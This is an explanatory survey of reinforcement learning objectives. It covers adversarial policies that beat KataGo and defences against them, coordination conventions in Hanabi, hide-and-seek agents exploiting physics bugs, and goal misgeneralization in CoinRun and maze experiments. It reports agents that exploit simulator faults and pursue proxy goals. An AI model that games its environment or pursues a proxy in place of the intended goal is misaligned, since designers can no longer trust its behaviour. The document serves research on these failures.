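A target position is an unusually simple goal. "Wash up the dishes" has many acceptable end states, and one state of a kitchen may satisfy several goals. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, note that HER assumes each state achieves a single, unique goal. They built a test with 512 goals from Craftax, a game in which the agent explores a newly generated world each time. The goals included standing next to a tree, holding a certain amount of wood and crafting a diamond pickaxe.

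Their method, LEO, uses a network that outputs a value for every action under every goal, so it can update all 512 goals from a single step without choosing a substitute goal. Updating them together was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times as fast as relabeling each step separately for every goal.

Matthews and colleagues designed LEO to learn more from each step, but updating every goal should also remove the bias in the ten-room example, because the algorithm no longer picks goals based on which ones the agent happened to reach. Each jump would count as a success for one room and a failure for the other nine, so jumping would have an average score of 0.1 for any room.

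On the full game, LEO achieved more goals than a version of the same learning algorithm that used HER, but HER did better on a simpler game with 136 goals. LEO also did worse than other methods on some easy goals, probably because its network has to produce answers for every goal at once. Training it alongside a conventional network that takes the commanded goal as an input largely solved this problem.

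LEO works only if the list of goals is finite and fairly short. For a maze where the target could be anywhere, Matthews and colleagues replaced each target with the nearest point on a grid, so the grid spacing limited how precisely the agent could aim. Someone also has to write a test for each goal, and a test for clean dishes that checks only for dirt would accept a cracked plate.

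## Does the opponent or partner in self-play become part of the objective?

In self-play, an agent's return depends partly on what another learner does. Let V(π, σ) be the expected return of policy π when the other player follows policy σ. During training, σ is usually a copy of π or an earlier version of it, but in use it may be a person or a program that somebody else trained. Even if the reward function is the same in both cases, the best policy may differ, depending largely on whether the players compete or cooperate.

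### Why competition is the favourable case

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as such a game, with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end for winning or losing. The reward comes from the rules, so the designer has little chance to get it wrong.

Every finite zero-sum game has a value, v. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second player has a strategy that limits the first player to at most v on average. A pair of such strategies is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

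Suppose two separate training runs reach different equilibria, (a, b) and (a′, b′), where a and a′ are strategies for the first player. If a then plays against b′, the first player's expected payoff u(a, b′) must satisfy

v ≤ u(a, b′) ≤ v

Strategy a guarantees the left-hand inequality, and b′ guarantees the right-hand one. The payoff is therefore exactly v, so equilibrium strategies from different runs are interchangeable. An equilibrium strategy keeps its guarantee even against opponents that never appeared in training, whereas a curriculum is safe only if it includes every task the agent will meet.

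The guarantee is only a minimum, though. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each option a third of the time. It earns 0 on average against anyone, even an opponent who always plays rock and would lose every round to paper. A designer who wants to beat particular weak opponents by as much as possible therefore wants a different strategy.

Self-play also has to reach the equilibrium, and it can fail to do so. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always learns the best reply to its latest copy moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) points out that some idealised forms of self-play provably converge. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a neural network can only approximate the equilibrium.

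### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a search explores possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much searching it does. KataGo trains on games against itself. The network learns to imitate the moves the search favors and to predict the winner.

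Wang and colleagues trained an attacker program to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early versions of KataGo and progressed to later ones that searched more. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first attacker, trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a new attacker. The new attacker exploited a different weakness. When KataGo's stones formed a ring around some of the attacker's stones, KataGo failed to protect the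 ring before the attacker could capture all of it.

This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

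The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker, so Go players can't all be ranked on a single scale of strength. Earlier research had argued that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger, so they should have been mostly absent at KataGo's level.

A policy's *exploitability* is how much its best possible opponent can earn above the game's value. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the game's value is 0.5, which each player earns under perfect play. An attacker wins 97% of games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. KataGo's reward was correct throughout, but it lacked practice against opponents that built these rings.

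### Defences that change the training games

Ring positions are easy to add to training once somebody knows about them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others.

KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest defence, which was to start a small share of self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack. They began in December 2022 with 0.08% of games and later used a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, and it beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. It won less often when KataGo searched more, with a win rate of 27% at 65,536 visits according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Another version of the attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even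 at 65,536 visits. The researchers also found a new "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

For the second defence, *iterated adversarial training*, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. The final network could beat all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended network, still won 81% of games at 512 visits. The new attacker's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made this attack harder. But the last attacker from the nine rounds, which had trained longer than its predecessors, won 42% of games against the final network even at 65,536 visits.

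The third defence tested whether the type of neural network caused the vulnerability. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board in small overlapping patches. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, this program was just short of superhuman strength and remained vulnerable to the original cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an agent that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same reasoning may have little reason to explore unusual positions.

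The first two defences changed the distribution of training games but not the reward. With them, KataGo learned to handle the examples it saw, but not slight variations that human players find no harder to answer. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training needs more diversity and that defences need to generalise better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one way to add diversity, a method called MAESTRO in which a curriculum chooses the opponent as well as the level.

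KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Afterwards, he said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on those terms. In August, the former world number one Ke Jie claimed on a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He described a method, learned from deliberately weak programs, of playing chaotic moves that draw the program into following along. Neither Shin's match nor Ke's remark shows whether current networks can withstand a newly trained attacker, so the 2024 experiments remain the better guide.

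### Ten levers and two strangers

In a cooperative game, even perfect training doesn't make strategies interchangeable. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

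Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1 every time. Nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so another pair may settle on a different one. Both pairs are then at an equilibrium, but an agent from one pair earns nothing when it plays with an agent from the other. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match with probability 1/9, so they earn about 0.11 on average, whereas they earn 0.9 if both choose the odd lever.

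The odd lever is therefore best with strangers, but an agent that maximises its self-play score never chooses it, because the payoff is 0.9 rather than 1. The payoffs are the same in both situations, but self-play optimises them for a partner whose choice is already coordinated with the agent's.

*Other-play* trains the agent for a partner that may have made a different arbitrary choice. In each episode, the algorithm randomly relabels the things that the rules treat as identical, separately for each player. Here, it shuffles the nine levers that pay 1. If an agent chooses the odd lever with probability q and one of the nine otherwise, its expected return is

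0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

The first term is the return from both agents choosing the odd lever. The second is the return from both choosing among the other nine and matching by chance. The expression is greatest at q = 1, where it equals 0.9. In the experiment, agents trained with other-play chose the odd lever and coordinated with separately trained copies, while self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed with partners they had not trained with.

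Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other designer can't do better with a different learning method. The proof assumes that the options have no labels or other shared associations. If the levers were numbered, two people might both choose number one and earn the full reward of 1.

### What agents learn to mean by a hint

Hanabi is a harder version of the same problem. Each player can see the other's cards but not their own, and together they must build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends if the players play three cards that don't fit on a stack, and the maximum score is 25.

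In Hanabi, players can score well by giving hints an agreed meaning beyond their literal content. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) call the arbitrary agreements that arise in self-play "handshakes" in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

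Pairing separately trained agents in this way is called *cross-play*. Hu and colleagues trained some agents with a standard self-play method, SAD (simplified action decoder), alone. They trained others with SAD plus other-play, SAD plus an extra task of predicting which of the agent's own cards are playable, or SAD plus both. For other-play, they relabeled the colours, which the rules treat identically. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and random seed.

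| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so a designer who looked only at them would have no reason to prefer one method over another. The prediction task improved cross-play by making agents rely more on what the cards actually were. Other-play didn't eliminate private conventions, because an agent can still use a hint of any colour as a signal to play a particular card, and relabeling the colours doesn't affect that rule.

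Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seeds, so that score poorly predicted how well it would play with people.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) later tested whether small differences in code cause similar trouble. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, they trained other-play agents on Yokai, another cooperative game, using 11 versions of the training code. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Other-play therefore seems robust to these differences, at least in this game, but the study did not include human partners.

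Other-play also depends on the designer knowing which parts of the game are interchangeable. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, note that these symmetries can be very hard to find and that agents can form overly specific conventions without them. Suppose two matching choices have the same total payoff, but one pays immediately and the other pays a step later. Swapping them changes the rules, so ordinary other-play doesn't treat them as interchangeable, yet separately trained agents may choose differently. Muglich and colleagues propose learning which relabelings leave the expected return of good policies unchanged, and report that training with these improves coordination between agents that weren't trained together.

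### Taking hints literally

*Off-belief learning* addresses conventions more directly by changing what an agent can infer from its partner's past actions. During training, the algorithm redraws the hidden cards as if the partner had chosen its earlier actions at random, simulates what would happen next from this altered state, and trains the agent on the result. A hint that two cards are red still shows that they are red, but the agent can't learn that the hint also means "play the first one". SAMPLR uses the same kind of invented outcome to stop a car from learning that ice is common.

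Agents trained in this way are at level 1. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them, and so on, so conventions can develop in a fixed order from a common starting point. The method needs a simulator that can produce the altered states. It also doesn't solve the lever game, where there are no earlier actions to interpret.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) introduces a measure of how far Hanabi players go beyond literal information. It calculates the probability that each card played would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and then subtracts the actual failure rate. If plays have a 40% chance of failing on this calculation but only 14% fail, the gap is 26 percentage points. A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards would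 also produce a positive gap.

The gap was 26.2 points for pairs of people, 16.4 points for people playing with AI partners, and −0.6 points for pairs of simple rule-based agents. Across levels 1 to 5 of off-belief learning, it rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points.

The partner made a large difference to how often people's choices failed. When people played with three different AI agents, the cards they chose had similar literal failure probabilities, between 38% and 41%, but the actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% to 34.4%. The actual rate was closest to the literal probability with the agent that chose hints without reasoning about intent. People's choices succeeded much more often when the agent chose hints with the person's likely response in mind.

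Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, compared the conventions themselves. About three quarters of the gap at level 5 came from agents immediately playing a card after a colour hint, even though the hint didn't reveal its number. People did this too, but they also used a convention called a finesse, where a player hints at one card to get the partner to play another. In one such situation, the literal failure probability was 69.6%, but people failed only 5.7% of the time. Level 5 agents rarely made these plays.

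The level 5 agents nevertheless scored 24.16 on average with each other, compared with 18.52 for the human games. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent would understand a human partner. The human games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may differ from both groups.

Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much the agents depended on their main convention. When they stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell by 2.03 points, and the agents often played the card a turn later instead. When the researchers stopped them from ever playing a card known only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points. The agents did not retrain under these restrictions, so the losses show how much the existing pair relied on the convention, not how well agents could learn to play without it.

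### Training for human partners

Other-play and off-belief learning assume that the eventual partner was trained by a similar method, which isn't true of human partners. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves worked well together but did badly with people. A person who takes an unexpected route can block the agent or leave it waiting for an ingredient that never arrives.

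In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes can't push an equilibrium player below its guaranteed value, but in a cooperative game, a partner can lower the shared return by making mistakes or by acting sensibly in ways the agent didn't expect. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to imitate recorded human play, then trained agents to work with that model. These agents coordinated better with people than agents trained by self-play did.

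The imitation model makes the designer's assumptions about the partner explicit, but it can be wrong too. Fukushima and Puphal found that agents trained to imitate human Hanabi players reproduced the conventions that people shared with off-belief agents but lost the ones that only people used. A partner's behaviour can also affect what the agent appears to pursue. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, for example, an agent learned to follow its partner.

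### An opponent that chooses the goals

Asymmetric self-play uses a second agent to generate practice tasks. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar et al., 2017) introduced a version with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice acts in the environment and then stops. Bob must either reach the same final state or return the environment to its starting state. Bob loses reward for every step it takes, and Alice earns reward for each step Bob takes beyond the number Alice took.

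This arrangement avoids one problem with teachers that look for difficult levels, because Alice can't win by setting an impossible target, at least when Bob has to repeat what Alice has just done. Alice also does better by choosing targets that are quick for itself but slow for Bob, which should keep the tasks near the edge of what Bob can do.

An equilibrium argument applies here too if outcomes are deterministic, both agents start from the same state, and Bob can learn a separate response to each target. Alice earns a reward only by setting a target that Bob reaches more slowly than Alice does. Bob could then do better by copying Alice's route, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium. At equilibrium, Alice must therefore earn nothing, which means that Bob reaches every target at least as fast as Alice could.

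Before that point, Alice's behaviour determines what Bob practises. If Alice has learned to push blocks but not to lift them, Bob will practise pushing, and stacking will have no weight in his trained objective, however much the designer cares about it. Alice may also have little incentive to learn to lift while pushing still produces targets that Bob finds difficult.

Luck can also distort the choice of goals. If Alice throws a block and it bounces to a random spot, Bob may be unable to repeat the result reliably. Alice can then keep earning a reward for a task that teaches Bob little, just as a curriculum that selects for high regret can keep choosing a maze with a hidden goal.

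OpenAI used a similar method to train a simulated robot arm in *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (2021). Alice moved objects around and earned a reward when Bob couldn't reproduce the arrangement. When Bob failed, it also learned by imitating Alice's successful attempt, so Alice influenced how Bob carried out tasks as well as which ones it practised. The researchers had to penalize Alice when objects left the working area. After training, Bob could do tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, such as stacking blocks and setting a table. Some methods for training language models now also pair a model that writes problems with one that solves them.

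### Hide-and-seek with faulty physics

Competition can also make agents search harder for faults in the environment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation period, the hiders received a reward of 1 on each step when no seeker could see any of them, and -1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the objects.

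The hiders first learned to run away, then to build shelters from boxes. The seekers responded by using ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Each new strategy changed the tasks the other team faced, while the reward stayed the same.

Once the ramps were locked, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which Baker and colleagues called "box surfing". They could do this because the simulator let an agent move itself while holding the box it was standing on. In other runs, hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them through the outer walls, and seekers used a fault in the contact physics to launch themselves into the air.

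The reward correctly recorded who was hidden and who was visible, but the simulator allowed moves that would be impossible in a real game. Training closer to equilibrium wouldn't remove these faults, because an equilibrium would protect each team against every strategy the simulator permits, including those that use the impossible moves. The designer would have to correct the physics or change the reward. Baker and colleagues added one penalty for agents that strayed too far outside the play area, because without it some hiders learned to take a box and keep running.

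## Can an agent learn the wrong goal from a correct reward?

In hide-and-seek, the reward was correct but the simulated physics was faulty. An agent can learn the wrong goal even when both are correct, because several goals may fit everything that happens in training. This is called goal misgeneralization, as when a robot arm trained with the shelf on the left keeps carrying blocks left after the shelf is moved to the right.

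### How it differs from incompetence and from a bad reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, and Shah and colleagues added more in the same year. Both groups distinguish it from incompetence, where an agent loses its skills in new surroundings and gets stuck or moves at random. A misgeneralizing agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could learn the task with little extra training compared with learning it from scratch. If the arm could not have reached a shelf on its right, carrying the block to the left would be a failure of skill.

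Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure the distinction. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function, and how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no aim. Each probability is an average over the possible reward functions or rules. If the first is higher but the agent earned little of the true reward, they count this as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid where any open square could be the goal, the probability that a path was goal-directed was above 99.9% for one that led straight to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation works only when there are few possible goals, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

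A designer can often tell a wrong reward from a misgeneralized goal by computing the written reward in the new situation. The bicycle agent that rode in circles earned a high return under the reward its designers had written, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes earns a low return because it is pursuing something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between an imperfect goal and a wrong lesson from the training data, and illustrates the second with an agent that ignored a coin.

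### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

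The training levels had varied layouts, so the agents had plenty of practice at running and jumping in unfamiliar places but none at finding a coin anywhere except at the end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and larger percentages reduced the misses further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. Their agent, trained with the coin fixed at the end, scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by bumping into them. When they trained an agent with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, it learned to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found a similar approach less effective in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, which was originally always in the upper right corner. As they let the cheese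 appear in a larger and larger region around that corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

It is harder to say what the CoinRun agent had learned instead. "Run right" and "run to the wall" both fit its behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Their algorithm also trains a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no clear difference. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same correct reward.

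Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal state of CoinRun agents did not represent the coin at all. As long as the coin never moved, the network could earn full reward without representing it, so it would be misleading to describe the agent as noticing the coin but preferring the wall.

### Short episodes and a misleading partner

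Shah and colleagues' *monster gridworld* shows that a setting much less obvious than an object's position can have the same effect. An agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and colliding with a monster gives −1. A shield gives no reward itself, but an agent carrying one destroys the next monster it meets and loses the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none.

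Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields are useful throughout the short episodes. Later on, the agents have often destroyed every monster, but those trained on 25 steps still kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as a random agent would.

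The short-episode agents were only partly wrong, since their behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. They had received rewards for apples and never for shields, so they had the information they needed. More training of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because each agent had trained for at least three billion steps and its performance had stopped changing. All the agents had the same reward and rules and differed only in episode length, which a designer might well shorten to speed up training.

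Unlike the gridworld, the other case was not designed to show the problem. Another group had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, in an order that changed from one episode to the next. The agent received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order but could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

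Shah and colleagues gave this agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following it despite the penalties and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so in principle it could have noticed the mistake and started exploring. Its training had rewarded only correct visits. The network was also trained to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner easier to follow but did not reward following. As with self-play in Hanabi, training had optimised the agent for one kind of partner. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

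An agent can also cause the change in its situation itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' grids, the agent earns 1 for every tree it chops down, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. The grid never resets, so there is no separate test. At first the agent chops so poorly that getting better at it always increases its reward. Once it chops well, it cuts down every tree in most copies of the grid, then earns almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. When the researchers prevented trees from growing back on an empty grid, the agent never recovered.

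Shah and colleagues say they built many of their examples to display the problem, so the examples prove that it can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this kind of case mathematically by comparing the true goal, which is the written reward, with a proxy goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. CoinRun levels with the coin at the end are close to this, since running to the end collects the coin. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than a set amount, C, short of the best return under the true goal. Moving the coin to the middle usually makes a level distinguishing.

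Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the monster gridworld, for example, situations with no monsters were rare in short episodes but common in long ones.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds one whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, they prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy meets this standard in training but pursues the proxy in deployment, where it falls more than βC short of the best return.

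The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Take a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, and it loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%. Even a policy that earns nothing in any distinguishing level loses at most

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

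on average, which is well within the tolerance of 0.02. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the same policy may earn nothing at all, which is the worst that the bound for unfinished curricula allows.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists and would pass. Policies that pursue the true goal also pass, and which policy training finds depends on the network, the algorithm and chance.

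### Judging a policy by its worst level

The failing policy passes because its failures barely lower the average. Minimax regret, the objective behind regret-based curricula, instead measures a policy on the level where its return is furthest below the best possible return. A policy that earns 0 in a level where it could have earned 1 has a regret of 1 there, whether such levels make up 1% of training or 0.0001%.

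Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest regret in any level is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best for any mix of levels the teacher could choose. They assume that the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal, with zero regret, in every level. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore on average over any mix. With a tolerance of 2%, the policy that earned nothing in distinguishing levels no longer passes.

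The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy goal is or which levels would expose it. This matters because the proxies in the monster gridworld and the partner-following agent would have been hard to guess. The converse also holds, so if a policy is within ε of the best for every possible mix of levels, its largest regret must be within ε of the lowest achievable.

The guarantee gets weaker if the teacher doesn't quite find the levels with the highest regret. If the teacher's choice falls δ short of the maximum at equilibrium, the policy can fall ε + δ short in deployment. Hidden information also weakens the guarantee, as it did in the T-shaped mazes. If even the best policy has a regret of 0.4 in some mazes, a policy can pursue a proxy in ordinary ones, with a regret of up to 0.4 there, without raising its largest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using Beukman and colleagues'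 remedy.

### A mouse in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks with a simulated mouse in 13-by-13 mazes. In two, the mouse earned a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In the third, it earned 1 for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The table gives the proxy in each task and how large the share of distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary random sampling stopped producing mice that pursued the proxy.

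| Task | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Mice that failed were still competent. They did well in the usual training levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

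Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling with two regret-based curricula. They used a version of PLR, which can choose only from levels that random sampling has already produced, and ACCEL, which also edits the levels it keeps and so can make many similar copies of a rare one. In Cheese in the Corner, both curricula succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed 10%. ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but only when given the exact regret. The researchers could calculate it because the mazes were small enough for a graph algorithm to find the best route.

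ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests when regret was estimated from experience. The estimate was the highest return that any attempt had earned in a level, minus the current policy's average return there. It is accurate only if some attempt has already earned close to the highest possible return. Suppose a mouse could earn 0.9 by opening chests promptly, but it always collects the keys first and earns 0.4. The highest return so far is then 0.4, so the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is 0.5. Chests were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse was unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. ACCEL therefore tended to pass over the levels it should have chosen, and because it can multiply the levels it selects, the error reduced its performance more than PLR's.

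Neither curriculum could help in the main experiments if no training level was distinguishing, because ACCEL's edits moved walls and starting positions but never separated the cheese from the corner or dish. When the researchers also allowed edits that separated them, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even if the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. ACCEL still worked without being given the proxy, but someone had to choose to let its edits move the cheese.

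Using a teacher that chose levels by the policy's lowest return instead of its largest regret failed badly. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the teacher kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The resulting mice couldn't find cheese even in its usual place.

The shares in the table are not general thresholds, because they depend on how conspicuous the proxy is and how long training lasts. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the proxy conspicuous by marking the dish in six layers of the mouse's input and the cheese in only one. When they marked the dish in only one layer too, random sampling became fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. With 0.1% distinguishing levels in the same task, random sampling gradually stopped producing mice that pursued the dish, but only after 200 million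 steps. This fits the theory, because longer training should reduce the tolerance ε. At lower shares, though, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling still gave worse results than most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

A good average can also hide failures in specific situations. The researchers tested one trained mouse per method, placing the cheese in each open square of a single maze in turn. Some mice usually collected the cheese but had blind spots, or squares where they failed to collect it.

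### What earlier tasks leave behind

Regret-based curricula reduce misgeneralization by presenting more of the levels that expose a proxy, but a curriculum that presents fewer of them can cause it. A designer who starts every early episode with the block in the gripper, just to the right of the shelf, trains the arm almost entirely on levels where moving left also puts the block on the shelf. The usual remedy is to end training on the real task, but the arm will learn the intended goal there only if that task includes enough levels where moving left doesn't put the block on the shelf.

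Evidence suggests that early stages of training can affect an agent's final goal even after the task has changed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on only one object, and another 96 went on to a second stage, usually with a different object. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one the agent reached first.

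The agents had never had to choose between objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents that had finished their second stage still favoured features of their first goal, even features that the second goal didn't share.

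If the two goals did share a feature, the agent valued that feature more and was slower to value anything new. Based on Brown and Young's findings, an agent that learns to reach a red cross and then a red diamond should end up valuing diamonds much less than if its first goal had not been red. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. This experiment measured what agents pursued, while the studies of early training and network damage measured only how well they performed.

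The experiment isn't a direct test of curricula, because the second object was a new goal and not a harder version of the first. The test mazes also had no right answer, since the training rewards didn't determine which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should choose. Langosco and colleagues found the same ambiguity in 2022, when they trained a mouse to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more. Their mathematical model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, but so far only in these mazes. The difference between the two results suggests that such predictions may not transfer easily to other environments.

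Goal relabeling should prevent one version of this problem, in which the arm learns to always move left. The arm trains on attempts that ended in many different places, and moving left would fail for most of those targets. This works only if some attempts end on the right, and it only prevents mistakes about properties that are part of the goal.

### Shaping, and rewards that are wrong in rare levels

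Reward shaping does not by itself prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. Potential-based shaping leaves every policy's shortfall unchanged, so a policy that passed without shaping while pursuing the proxy still passes with it. A bonus also can't distinguish two goals in levels where they coincide. If the coin is always at the end of the level, a bonus for getting closer to the coin is practically the same as a bonus for getting closer to the end.

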